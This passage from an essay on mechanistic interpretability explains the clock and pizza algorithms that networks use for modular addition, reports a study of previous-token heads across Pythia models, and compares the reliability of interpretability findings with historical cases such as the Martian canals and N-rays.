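These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer z by cos(x + y − z), which is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

With 113 positions, the answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore uses several frequencies, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes. If the angles go round the circle 20 times as fast, the neighbouring answers score only 0.44. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the right answer's total clearly the highest.

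Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the network's weights and activations and by removing chosen frequencies from its calculations. They also used it to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Their measurements showed the trigonometric mechanism growing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, a change that its accuracy did not reveal. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts responsible appeared before the sharp improvement on new examples.

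Other networks do the same task differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarises the work of Zhong and colleagues, who in 2023 described a second algorithm and named the two "clock" and "pizza". A pizza network adds the two positions on the circle as arrows, without multiplying anything. For 9 and 5 this gives

(0, −1) + (−0.87, 0.5) = (−0.87, −0.5)

which points to 7, the average of 9 and 5. The pair 8 and 6 also points to 7, but 1 and 1 points to 1, on the opposite side of the circle. All three pairs add up to 2, so the rest of the network has to give the same answer for opposite points. The pair 10 and 4 adds up to 2 as well, but its arrows cancel and leave nothing to read at that frequency. In a clock network the distance between the two numbers makes no such difference, so researchers can tell the algorithms apart by experiment.

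A network can even contain more than one algorithm at once, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024). So it would have been a mistake to conclude from one thoroughly tested network that transformers in general add this way.

Clock and pizza networks combine their inputs differently, but they may share a more abstract method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the sets overlap at the correct answer. In one pizza network that added modulo 59, a group of neurons picked out numbers about four apart.

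Researchers can miss a structure by using the wrong analysis, as they did with modular multiplication. They broke the activity of networks that multiply into frequencies, as they had for addition, found a mixture of all frequencies, and inferred that these networks used a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mixture came from the analysis. The researchers had arranged the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition, whereas a different order suits multiplication.

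With a modulus of 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth. Multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents, 2 + 4 = 6, and the sixth power is 1, which matches the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. Once the numbers are in this order, only a few frequencies matter and the network's method looks much like the clock. The earlier analysts' results really were disordered, but their method of analysis caused the disorder.

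### A component that recurs across language models

Evidence this complete is much harder to get for a model trained on ordinary text. These networks did only modular addition, which mathematicians already understood. There are signs that larger models use related methods, and Fel and colleagues cite several papers from 2024 to 2026 that report similar frequencies in language models doing modular addition.

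One of the better-supported recent findings concerns the first part of the induction circuit, a head that attends to the previous token. Trott looked for such heads in 36 Pythia models, with nine random seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. He ran the models on ten stories at 16 points during training and recorded how much each head attended to the previous token.

In models of every size, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the strongest such head in each model explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions in the network varied more. Checkpoints from the start of training served as a control, since models that had learned very little did not show the pattern.

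As Trott says, where a head attends does not establish what it does. Haklay and colleagues found that one head published as a previous-token head often attended more to other tokens. But there is causal evidence for the wider circuit, because Makou and colleagues changed the answers of larger Pythia models by moving internal states between copying prompts. Together these results make a good case that language models, at least in the Pythia family, learn a mechanism for copying repeated text. They do not show that other, more interesting behaviours have equally simple mechanisms.

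Using Trott's result, a researcher could also write down when a previous-token head should appear in a new model, and then train the model to find out. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that most circuit research studies a single model, often at a single point in training, and hardly ever predicts what a model will contain before it is trained. They give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a tongue to match must live in Madagascar. Other naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

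### Where the comparison with Mars fails

The researchers who tested curve detectors and modular addition could do things that no astronomer or N-ray physicist could, but they lacked some of the help that earlier scientists eventually had.

| | Mars or a faint spark | A neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Blurred light, judged by eye | Every weight and activation |
| Repetition | The air moved and the spark flickered | The same input can give the same activations every time |
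| Intervention | None on Mars, some in the laboratory | Any part, and the change can be undone |
| Controls | Few, and often slow | Random networks, often cheap |
| Number of candidates | Hundreds of canals, a few kinds of ray | Often tens of thousands of features, sometimes millions |
| Independent instrument | Photographs, and for Mars a spacecraft | Few, since most tools read the same activations |
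| Definition of the thing sought | A line on the ground, a ray that bends | No agreed definition of a feature |

Most of the access is useful only if someone has time to use it. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons and spent months. If a team took three months over every ten features, it would need about 1,800 years to get through an SAE with 73,728 entries. Software can run many of the tests much faster, but then people have to trust labels and scores that nobody has examined closely. The best-tested readings are therefore a poor guide to how reliable an ordinary label is.

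Repeating a computation exactly removes the flicker that affected Blondlot's photographs, but it also reproduces any artefact. If feature absorption makes an SAE feature fail to activate on certain words, it will miss the same words every time anyone runs the SAE on the same text.

The shortage of independent instruments is harder to overcome. Biologists could check a stained network against evidence from an enzyme and a radioactive sugar. An SAE, a probe and an activation describer all start from the same activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers came closer to an independent check on the curve detectors by reading the weights and building a working copy by hand. Nobody has done that for most features of a language model.

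Astronomers on both sides also agreed that a canal was a long, narrow line on the surface of Mars, so a spacecraft could check for one by photographing the right place. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. The curve detectors show that part of this problem remains. One researcher can count ten neurons, another a larger set of SAE features, and a third can find a single loop, and all three can predict fairly well how the network responds to a curve. No observation could settle which of them has found the network's real features, because they have not agreed on what would make a feature real.
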